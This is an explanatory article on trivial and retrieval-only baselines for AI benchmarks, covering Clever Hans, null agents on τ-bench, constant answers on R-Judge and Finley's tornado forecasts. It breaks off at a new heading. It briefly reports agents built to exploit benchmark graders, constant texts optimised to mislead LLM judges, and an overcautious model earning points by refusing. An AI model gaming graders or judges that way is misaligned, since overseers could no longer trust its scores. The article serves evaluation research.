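# Trivial and retrieval-only baselines for creativity and reasoning benchmarks

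## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers in artificial intelligence use benchmarks to measure abilities such as reasoning and creativity, and usually report the result as a percentage. To interpret that percentage, readers need to know what a very simple system would score on the same problems. A program that always gives the same reply, or picks answers at random, is a trivial baseline. A program that can look up existing answers but cannot make new ones is a retrieval-only baseline. Neither can reason or invent anything, so if either scores well on a benchmark, a good score on it is poor evidence of those abilities.

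### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten exhibited his horse, Hans, every day in a Berlin courtyard. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time, and spelled words using a table that assigned each letter a pair of numbers. Experienced educators placed him at about the level of a 13- or 14-year-old child. He performed for strangers even when his master was away, which made a circus trick seem unlikely, and a group of thirteen men who looked for tricks that September found none. Many people took this as a finding that the horse could think. Carl Stumpf, a Berlin psychologist in the group, objected that they had never examined that question.

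Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments between 13 October and 29 November 1904. (Later accounts often give 1907, the year Pfungst's book came out in German.) Pfungst put each kind of problem to the horse twice, once with a questioner who knew the answer and once with one who did not (*Clever Hans*, Pfungst, 1911). For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total.

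| Problem | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number shown on a card | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Find a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the right-hand column to luck. Hans tended to tap 3 under almost any conditions, and 3 was sometimes the right answer. Hans's admirers had already noticed that he did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer. They explained that such a sensitive animal could tell, and lost respect for the questioner.

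Next Pfungst put large blinders on Hans to hide the questioner. Hans got 2 of 35 problems right (6%) when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. In another 11 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner.

Hans the horse needed to see the questioner's head move. A questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the expected number came, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. When Pfungst asked him to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14. A questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get the right answer, though retellings often say that Hans read faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) is one of these retellings, and it also traces how "Clever Hans" became a name in machine learning for models that rely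 on unintended cues.

In his neatest experiment, Pfungst took the horse's place himself. He stood beside a person who was thinking of a number or a simple sum, tapped with his hand, and stopped when he saw the person's head jerk. All but two of the 25 people gave the answer away. In a second series, people thought of one of four or six ideas, such as "up" or "no", and Pfungst named the idea from movements of their heads and eyes. Over 350 tests with twelve people, he was right 73% of the time, while guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time at best. Nobody had told Pfungst the sums in the first experiment, so his results showed that correct tapping did not require arithmetic.

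Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a NeurIPS 2025 keynote, presents Pfungst as an example to follow. Mitchell argues that researchers should think of other strategies that could produce the behaviour they observe and design control experiments for them. She considers this perhaps the most important principle of evaluation, and one that AI researchers largely ignore.

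### Terms

A *benchmark* is a collection of problems plus a *scoring rule*, which turns replies into points. The *capacity* is the ability that the benchmark's makers want to measure, and the *task* is what the solver has to do. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. Its task is to read a problem and reply with a short answer, which earns one point if it exactly matches the stored answer and none otherwise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K down this way, using "phenomenon" for capacity and "metric" for scoring rule. It reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the capacity.

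A *shortcut* is a way to get correct answers on a benchmark without using the capacity it is meant to measure. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, imagines a collection of pictures with statements about them, where every statement that mentions giraffes is true and every other statement is false. A program can judge all the statements correctly by checking for the word "giraffe", without using the pictures.

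A *baseline* is a simple system, such as a program that answers "12" to every GSM8K problem, that researchers run on a benchmark to compare its score with those of other systems. The *floor* is the highest score reached by any baseline known to lack the capacity the benchmark is meant to measure. If the always-12 program scored 2% and a program that copied a number from the question scored 4%, the floor would be 4%.

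A system that relies on a shortcut can easily pass the usual test in machine learning, which is to try it on examples it has not seen before. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Sorting by shape would also have worked, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so no number of new pictures from the same source would show which rule a solver was using. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were really smelling the paint, though this story rests on a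 personal communication from one researcher.

### The argument

The claim that a model can reason because it scored 82% rests on an argument that authors seldom write out. As Schlangen states it, doing the task well requires certain capabilities, and this system does the task well, so it has made progress on those capabilities. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets, adopts his requirement that the capabilities be definable without reference to the task and carry over to other tasks.

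Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general form into a formula:

M ∧ A → I

M is the measured score, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions that make the conclusion follow. How much A has to contain depends on I. If the conclusion is only that the system will do about as well on new examples of the same kind, the assumptions are mostly statistical. There must be enough examples, drawn independently from one source, and none of them can have been used in building the system. The star-and-moon network met those conditions. A conclusion about a capacity needs more assumptions, including something like the assumption that a system without the capacity would not score this high.

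One can test that assumption by building such a system and running it:

1. This agent lacks the capacity by construction.
2. It scores *s* on the benchmark.
3. So a score of *s* on the benchmark is not by itself evidence of the capacity.

The same applies to scores below *s*. Kodner and Gupta (2020) state this principle in almost the same terms in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* and give an example. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen had taken an LSTM, a type of neural network, trained it a little further on sentences of one grammatical type, and measured how much better it then predicted new sentences. Its predictions improved more for sentences of the same type than for other types, and they took this as a sign that the network represented syntax.

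Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three before it and so cannot represent the nested structure of a sentence. They also repeated it with the LSTM after scrambling the word order of the extra training sentences. With each model, the effect appeared for six of the seven sentence types. It was smaller than in the original study, but that study had set no minimum effect size, so both baselines would have passed. The n-gram model is the clearer baseline because the LSTM had already been trained on ordinary English and may have picked up some syntax from it.

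Premise 1 needs the most care, because a baseline is no use for this argument if it still has access to what its designers meant to remove. Pfungst's first blinders for the horse Hans were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could say whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it look as though Hans did not need to see anyone to answer correctly.

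Premise 1 does not need a full definition of the capacity. Among the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that define what they measure, 47.8% use a contested definition. But people who disagree about what reasoning is can still agree that a program which always replies "12" is not reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend negative definitions of this sort where there is no consensus, and give the example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

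This argument does not show that another system with a score of *s* lacks the capacity. A schoolchild who got 29 sums right out of 31 would have done as well as Hans did with a questioner who knew the answers, but the child might simply be able to add. Schlangen allows for this in a footnote, suggesting that humans may be able to do a task only by using the capability, because they would never pick up the statistical pattern that a program exploits. The baseline shows that the score alone cannot distinguish the child from the horse. That takes a further test, such as Pfungst's. A child who can add would have passed it, because the child does not need a questioner who knows the answer.

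In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) goes further and holds that a benchmark fails altogether if a system without the target mechanism can satisfy it. That seems too strict for scores that come in degrees. If an agent without the capacity gets 30%, then a score of 30% is not evidence of the capacity, but a score of 90% still might be.

### Two ways a benchmark can fail

An agent that lacks the capacity a benchmark is meant to measure can still get points in two ways. It can do the task by some other route, or the grader can give it points for a task it did not do. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) name two conditions that rule this out. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for benchmarks in which a program works through a job in several steps, such as repairing software or changing a flight booking. *Task validity*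 means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the capacity. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has done the task. They assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

Hans is a case of failed task validity. He tapped the right number, and the spectators counted correctly, but he found the number without doing arithmetic.

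Outcome validity failed on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips. Its grader tested each program on random inputs but varied only their values, never their shape or memory layout, so programs that would break on other inputs still passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by 31 percentage points. Both conditions are "if and only if" statements, so a benchmark can also violate them by giving scores that are too low. On OSWorld, which tests whether a program can operate a computer, 13 of 46 web-browser problems stopped working because the websites had changed, and one agent's score on that part was 28 points too low.

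Task validity and outcome validity are not always easy to tell apart. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returns nothing passes some tasks because the customer asks for something impossible and the booking should stay unchanged. The fault could lie with the task, which can be passed without knowing the ticket rules, or with the grader, which counts an empty response as a correct refusal. Zhu and colleagues list the case under task validity in one place and outcome validity in another.

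Fixed programs are appealing as graders because they always give the same verdict on the same answer, but this consistency is easy to mistake for correctness. SWE-bench, τ-bench and OSWorld all use such graders, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that nobody has yet measured how well their rules capture the intended capability. There is therefore no basis for reading a score of 82% of the points on one of these benchmarks as 82% of the capability.

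### What each baseline takes away

The surest way to secure premise 1 is to remove something an honest solution needs. A *null agent* produces output that does not depend on the task, either doing nothing or always giving the same reply. A *partial-input baseline* gets the question without a necessary part, such as the picture in a question about a picture. A *surface-similarity solver* may see everything, but it can answer only by picking or copying whatever shares the most pixels or words with the question. A *retrieval-only agent* can return items from a fixed collection but cannot alter or combine them.

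Two writers of Hans's day thought he had no intelligence, only an enormous mechanical memory, which would make him close to a retrieval-only agent. One of them called him a "four-legged computing machine". Pfungst also tested this theory. Someone told Hans a number or a day of the week, then a questioner who had not heard it came in and asked Hans what it was. Hans gave 2 correct answers out of 10, one of which was the number 3.

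## Agents that do nothing, repeat one answer or act at random

The easiest way to find out whether a benchmark awards points for no work is to submit nothing and look at the score. A null agent can submit an empty file, never use its tools, or reply "yes" to everything. A random agent picks among the allowed answers by chance, so it will sometimes find right answers that a constant reply would miss. *Exhaustive search* tries or lists every possible answer until one is accepted. Unlike the other two, it responds to the task, and it works best where the grader allows many attempts or ignores wrong answers submitted with the right one.

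An agent that always gives the same reply, written to mislead the grader, is still a null agent by the definition, but its score mostly reflects how easy the grader is to fool. Other agents go further and attack the grading software. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a single task, because it was built to exploit the graders.

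A plain null agent does not try to exploit flaws in the benchmark. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an assistant that had to summarise a chapter but only read the file and wrote nothing. The benchmark's own validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the grader still gave it a perfect score.

### τ-bench's airline tasks

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent under test talks to the customer, uses tools to read and change a database, and has to follow a written policy. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

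The grader checks only whether the final database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced and, for some tasks, whether the agent's messages contain certain text. EvalScope's *tau2 bench* documentation page reproduces a task record from the 2025 version. In it, a customer called Emma Kim wants to cancel a booking, but only if she gets a refund. If the agent refuses, she is to argue that someone told her she didn't need insurance. The lists of correct actions and of facts that the agent must communicate are both empty. The only other criterion is a note that the agent should refuse.

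An agent that gives in to Emma Kim's request changes the database and fails, while one that looks up the booking, checks the policy and refuses leaves the database unchanged and passes. An agent that returns nothing also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged too.

Zhu and colleagues ran that last agent, which passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tried a form of exhaustive search, an agent that outputs all the data it has. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks require only a trivial piece of text, such as "4", somewhere in the reply.

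*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the retail test by feeding an empty transcript to the official scorer, and counted 5 passes in 115 (4.3%). This is slightly below Zhu and colleagues' figure, and both are far below the airline figure, since few retail tasks end with nothing to change and nothing to report.

The do-nothing agent does even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. Real models' scores fall quickly as *k* rises. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from about 61% with one attempt to about 25% with eight. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any *k*.

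*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives scores for 14 models on the same 50 airline tasks. All used the same general-purpose scaffold, which is the program that passes instructions to a model and carries out its tool calls. At least seven of the 14 scored below the null agent. The table shows some of them, with Zhu and colleagues' null agent added.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
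| Claude Opus 4 | 44% |
| Null agent | 38% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 30% |
| o3 (medium effort) | 20% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% |

In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the work with Zhu, Kang said that an agent that does nothing outperforms o4-mini at high effort. It does outperform the o4-mini run that scored 18%, but not the one that scored 56% on the project's web leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, using a scaffold built for tool calling. Much of the difference between the two runs is due to the scaffold.

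A model that scores below the null agent's 38% may still have done useful work. GPT-5's 30% is 15 tasks. All 15 could be among the 31 that a null agent fails, in which case GPT-5 did a fair amount of real work but got the refusals wrong. All 15 could also be tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, and the score doesn't show which is true. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks (54%). A null agent passes only 19, so at least 8 of the 27, or 16 percentage points of the score, required the model to do something.

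Models have since scored well above this baseline. In Sierra's March 2026 announcement of *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reason before replying scored about 85% on the tasks used to compare text with voice.

### Isn't doing nothing sometimes right?

One could argue that τ-bench should give the null agent the points on those 19 tasks because it produced the right outcome. A good customer-service agent refuses some requests, and a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged.

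Refusal tasks have some justification, because without them the benchmark would reward an agent that cancels and refunds whatever anyone asks. Restraint also matters a great deal in the tasks that do need action. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents' errors on τ-bench, separating actions that change the environment from those that only read it. Each additional departure from the correct path in an action that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail tasks.

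But the null agent left Emma Kim's request unanswered instead of refusing it. Anyone who read the transcript alongside the note "Agent should refuse" would fail the agent, and a better grader could do the same.

A better grader would still give points to an agent that tells every customer, "I'm sorry, I can't do that," because refusing is the correct response to some tasks, such as Emma Kim's. But the agent can't tell which requests it should refuse and which it should carry out, and the benchmark is meant to test that ability. Its 38% score depends only on how many tasks call for a refusal. If 30 of the tasks had done so instead of 19, it would have scored 60%. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would reveal the problem, since the agent would score 100% on refusals and 0% on everything else.

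*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same problem in translating database programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the original program's outputs with the translation's and counted two empty sequences as identical. Of the first 20 programs, 11 produced no output under Oracle, so producing no output was correct in those cases, just as refusing is right for Emma Kim. An empty translation beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point.

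The remedy in *Beyond Leaderboards* is a rule for choosing headline metrics. A metric *f* is admissible only if

f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), with ε > 0

where the reference agent is a real system and ε is a margin. Nor may anyone use a metric that fails the rule to tune an agent automatically, which makes sense, since the tuning could end in an agent that does nothing. The rule is cheap and worth having, but the verdict depends on the reference agent. With GPT-4o as the reference, τ-bench's airline score is inadmissible (35% against 38%). With Claude Opus 4.1 it is admissible for any margin up to 16 points. The tasks and the grader are the same in both cases.

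### What later versions changed

In June 2025 Sierra released a successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). It adds a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. A program builds each task from functions that break the customer's phone, functions that repair it and functions that test whether it works. One task begins with airplane mode on and the SIM card out of place, and the agent passes if the phone has service at the end. The program verifies that each task stays unsolved until all the repairs are in place, so an agent that does nothing fails. The program generated 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

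Some telecom problems have no repair, so the null agent could have passed them by doing nothing. *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the code, says the generator handles these problems by requiring the agent to transfer the customer to a human, and the grader checks that it did.

The airline and retail tasks kept the original checks. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) reuses the τ² airline reward unchanged. That reward multiplies two conditions, the right final database and the required facts. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but this doesn't affect the score. An agent that immediately handed every customer over to a human should therefore still pass a task like Emma Kim's, because the database would stay the same and the task requires no facts.

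The τ³-bench release of March 2026 corrected wrong answer keys in the older tasks and tightened the grading criteria. Many of the fixes came from an audit at Amazon. Sierra did not mention the null agent in the announcement. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton subset, keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. It leaves out tasks with faulty descriptions or answer keys, such as keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, but it was not screened for tasks a null agent can pass. A null agent passed 19 of the original 50 tasks (38%) and could score anything from 0% to 73% on the subset, depending on how many of those 19 remain. Someone would have to run the agent again to find its score.

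WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, includes some questions with no answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these questions marks an empty reply as correct.

Other benchmark makers now run the null agent before they publish. It scores zero on all 300 tasks in *Anchor* (2026), which uses business software, and on all 40 in *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance. The check in *Anchor* catches tasks that start out solved and grading rules that accidentally accept missing work. Both projects also replay a correct solution to check that the tasks can be solved, since any agent would score zero on impossible tasks.

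An agent that does nothing scores zero if every task requires a change, but a benchmark like that might not test restraint. *CFAgentBench* handles this better than τ-bench did. Its grader checks for both required and forbidden changes, so an agent fails if it does nothing or does too much. In tasks that involve money, the agent must prepare the payment but not send it.

### Always answering "unsafe"

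Giving the same answer every time works especially well on tests with only two possible answers. In R-Judge, a safety benchmark of this kind, a model reads the record of what an AI agent did and judges whether the behaviour was safe or unsafe. In a July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues ran R-Judge on models from 2024 and 2025 and got usable results from 21. Of the benchmark's 571 records, 52.7% are labelled "unsafe", so a model that always answers "unsafe" would be 52.7% accurate.

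R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe. *Recall* is the share of the unsafe records that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time. Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. The program catches all of them, so its recall is 1. It calls every record unsafe and is right about a share π of them, so its precision is π. Therefore

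F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues stress that all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. They still score below a program that cannot, because they miss many unsafe records and F1 does not directly count safe records that are correctly identified.

Two other models show that very different behavior can produce nearly the same F1. o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records, the highest share of any model, and got an F1 of 0.702, just 0.012 above the constant answer. Llama-3.1-8B called nearly everything unsafe and passed only 4% of the safe records, but its F1 also works out at about 0.70.

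*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall, the share of unsafe records that a model flags, and *specificity*, the share of safe records that it passes. o3-mini scores 0.76 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.52, while a program that ignores the records can expect 0.5. Always answering "unsafe" gives ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, and always answering "safe" gives ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. Answering "unsafe" at random with probability *p* gives an expected recall of *p* and an expected specificity of 1 − *p*, which average 0.5 for every *p*. Specificity alone would not expose these baselines, because always answering "safe" scores 1 on it.

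F1, however, gives different guessing strategies different scores. A program that flips a fair coin for each record has a precision of about π and a recall of about one half, so its F1 on R-Judge is roughly 0.51. A researcher who tried only the coin would set the floor too low, at 0.51, and conclude that a model scoring 0.57 had cleared it. The constant answer's score also depends on the mix of records. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. These properties of F1 are not specific to R-Judge, and statisticians have known about them for years.

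### Constant replies written to mislead a judge

Many benchmarks for open-ended writing use a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, for instance, the judge picks the better of two replies to an instruction, one from the model under test and one from a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted null models to three such benchmarks.

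Zheng and colleagues tried answering all 805 instructions with the same text, either "Pick me!" or one of a range of self-praising replies. Each text won less than 1% of its comparisons. They then wrote a constant text to mislead the judge and optimised it without using the benchmarks' own instructions.

| Benchmark | Optimised constant reply | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
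| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The judge in all three cases was a GPT-4 model from November 2023, so these results do not show how easily the same approach would fool the judges of 2026.

The optimised text cannot follow instructions, so a win rate of 86.5% on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in 2024 did not by itself prove that a system could. But a model built to answer the question does not produce such text by accident. For an entry whose replies anyone could read, the plausible alternative explanations were more ordinary, such as the judge's bias towards long answers. The result mattered most where someone had a motive to cheat and nobody looked at the outputs.

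The do-nothing score on τ-bench, 38%, is much lower but more troubling in this respect. An overcautious model might well refuse most requests without trying to cheat, and it would score points for doing so.

### Random play and exhaustive search

On a multiple-choice test, the best constant answer is at least as tough a baseline as random guessing. With four options, the expected score from uniform guessing is the mean of the scores from always answering A, B, C or D, and the best of those four scores can't be lower than their mean. If C is the right answer to 40% of the questions, always answering C scores 40%, while guessing scores 25% on average.

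*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compares 18 methods of choosing whether a tool-using agent should act, search, ask the user or commit to an answer at each decision point. The baseline repeats the best single action throughout, and 15 of the 18 methods did worse than it. Choosing a legal action at random scored 0.063 points of utility below this baseline, and always committing scored 0.210 below. The best method, the paper's own trained controller, scored only 0.009 above the baseline, and the interval around that gain includes zero once the analysis allows for related tasks.

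Random agents are more informative on tasks that take a long series of steps. *CogArena* (2026) puts AI agents through interactive behavioural experiments, and its baselines include a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Across a hundred sessions, the script's overall score averaged 31.31. Much of that came from the part of the score for finishing the experiment, since a script that keeps pressing keys always finishes. On the other two parts it averaged 0.159 and 0.184 out of 1.

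In an earlier run, the script's random key-pressing too easily passed several checks for particular patterns of behaviour. The makers tightened two of these checks, replaced one and dropped another. After that, the script passed each check in fewer than half of its sessions. The makers had also stopped counting some measures on which the script could do well just by responding instantly.

Some benchmarks use a random agent in their scoring. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) replaces each missing answer with an uninformative one, which on one task is a label drawn at random. It rescales the scores so that such answers earn zero.

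Random play approaches exhaustive search when an agent can make many attempts. Suppose that a game offers five actions at each step and that only one sequence of four actions wins. A random player succeeds once in 5⁴ = 625 attempts on average, so its chance of winning at least once in a thousand attempts is about 80%. If the winning sequence has ten steps, that chance falls to about one in ten thousand. A random-play score therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

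The best-known use of exhaustive search on a reasoning benchmark was on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system can learn something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a public competition in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden test tasks by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until it found some that reproduced the examples. Chollet and his colleagues later reported that the entries together had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, using variants of the same brute-force approach.

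It is harder to say what these programs lack than what a null agent lacks. They use the examples to rule out every combination of grid operations that does not fit. People chose those operations, and so supplied some of the understanding. Someone who thinks reasoning is largely a search through possibilities could say that the winning program reasoned, but clumsily. By Chollet's definition, it was not doing what ARC is meant to test, because it learned nothing from one task that helped with the next and made up for that with computing power. The 49% is not a strict floor, because no single program reached it, but it does mean that this kind of search could solve nearly half of the hidden tasks.

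## Measuring a score against the right floor

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, so another agent's 54% is less impressive than it looks. A *skill score* combines the two numbers. It is the share of the distance from a floor to a perfect score that a system covers:

skill = (S − S_floor) / (S_perfect − S_floor)

Here that is (54 − 38) / (100 − 38) = 0.26. A system that only matches the floor has a skill of 0, a perfect system has a skill of 1, and a system below the floor has a negative skill. When S is the percentage of correct answers, the same number comes from counting errors:

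skill = 1 − (the system's errors) / (the floor's errors)

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on which baseline supplies the floor. Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began testing tornado forecasts. Twice a day he used the latest weather maps to judge whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. In July he published the results for March to May, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools into one table.

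| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680), or 96.6% of the time. Some districts scored 100% for all three months, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR. Any district scores 100% if it has no tornadoes and nobody forecasts one.

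Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied in the same journal two months later. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces the opening of Gilbert's article. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, but he objected to counting the two kinds of forecast together as if they were equally difficult. Anyone could match or beat Finley's percentage "without any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornado every time. That forecast would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

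With the constant forecast as the floor, Finley's skill is

(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44 / 51 = −0.86

He made 95 errors where the constant forecast would have made 51.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced *kappa* in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. It also works for forecasts, with the forecaster as one rater and the weather as the other. Kappa is a skill score with a particular floor:

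κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The *observed agreement*, p_o, is simply accuracy. The *expected agreement*, p_e, is the accuracy of someone who gives each answer as often as the forecaster did but hands the answers out at random. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times in 2,803, and a tornado appeared 51 times in 2,803. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would agree on "tornado" or on "no tornado" with probability

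p_e = (100/2,803 × 51/2,803) + (2,703/2,803 × 2,752/2,803) = 0.0006 + 0.9468 = 0.9474

So κ = (0.9661 − 0.9474) / (1 − 0.9474) = 0.36.

The same 2,803 forecasts therefore have a skill of −0.86 or 0.36, depending on the floor. Listing each forecaster's errors makes the reason clear.

| Forecaster | Hits | False alarms | Misses | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no tornado" | 0 | 0 | 51 | 51 | 98.2% |
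| Finley | 28 | 72 | 23 | 95 | 96.6% |
| 100 tornado forecasts placed at random (average) | 1.8 | 98.2 | 49.2 | 147.4 | 94.7% |

Finley made more errors than the constant forecast and fewer than the random forecast. The random forecast does worst because it has to predict 100 tornadoes, and almost all of those predictions are false alarms.

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as one error each, so forecasting a tornado improves accuracy only if the forecast is right more than half the time. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 28% of the time and therefore lowered his accuracy. But his 28 hits were about 15 times as many as chance would have given him, which clearly shows some skill at predicting tornadoes.

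Gilbert wrote that the constant forecast won in every period Finley had published. The figures Murphy reprints contain one exception, the eight-hour forecasts for May. Finley predicted only 10 tornadoes there and 8 occurred, so he scored 98.6% against the constant forecast's 97.5%, a skill of 0.43. In March, only 6 of his 43 tornado forecasts came true.

Whether Finley's forecasts were worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a missed tornado does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm. Finley's errors then do as much harm as 72 + 23*c* false alarms, and the constant forecast's do as much as 51*c*. Finley's forecasts do less harm if *c* is more than 72/28, or about 2.6, and most people would put it far higher. A writer named Nichols similarly argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast might still justify a tornado warning.

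### Choosing the floor and the measure

A fixed floor cannot change the order of systems on a leaderboard, because every score goes through the same formula. Kappa gives each system its own floor, which depends on how often the system gives each answer, so the order can change. For example, the constant forecast has higher accuracy than Finley's forecasts but a lower kappa, which is exactly 0.

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, shows what this means for a forecaster who wants a good score. Finley could have flipped a coin before each tornado forecast and issued it only on heads. He would have lost about half of his useful warnings, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%. The last column below shows this version, calculated from Stephenson's counts.

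| Measure | Always "no tornado" | Finley | Finley with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Skill against always "no tornado" | 0 | −0.86 | −0.45 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Peirce's measure | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The last two measures also date from 1884. Gilbert left out the thousands of correct "no tornado" forecasts and subtracted the hits that a random forecaster would get:

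(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.22

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52

Peirce's measure is balanced accuracy, which exposed the always-"unsafe" program on R-Judge, rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0. The constant and random floors are both 0, so nobody has to choose between them. However, false alarms barely lower the score when the event is rare. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, his score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50.

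The mathematician M. H. Doolittle worked out the formula now known as kappa in 1888 but did not recommend it. He thought it was a mistake to average successes on such different kinds of forecast, and that correcting the average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". That seems too harsh, since kappa does at least show that Finley's forecasts were better than chance. But Doolittle was right that no choice of floor can fix a measure that treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equal.

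When a system clearly has some of the capacity being tested but still scores below the constant answer, as Finley did, it is better to change the measure or report the two kinds of case separately.

### How point adjustment flatters random scores

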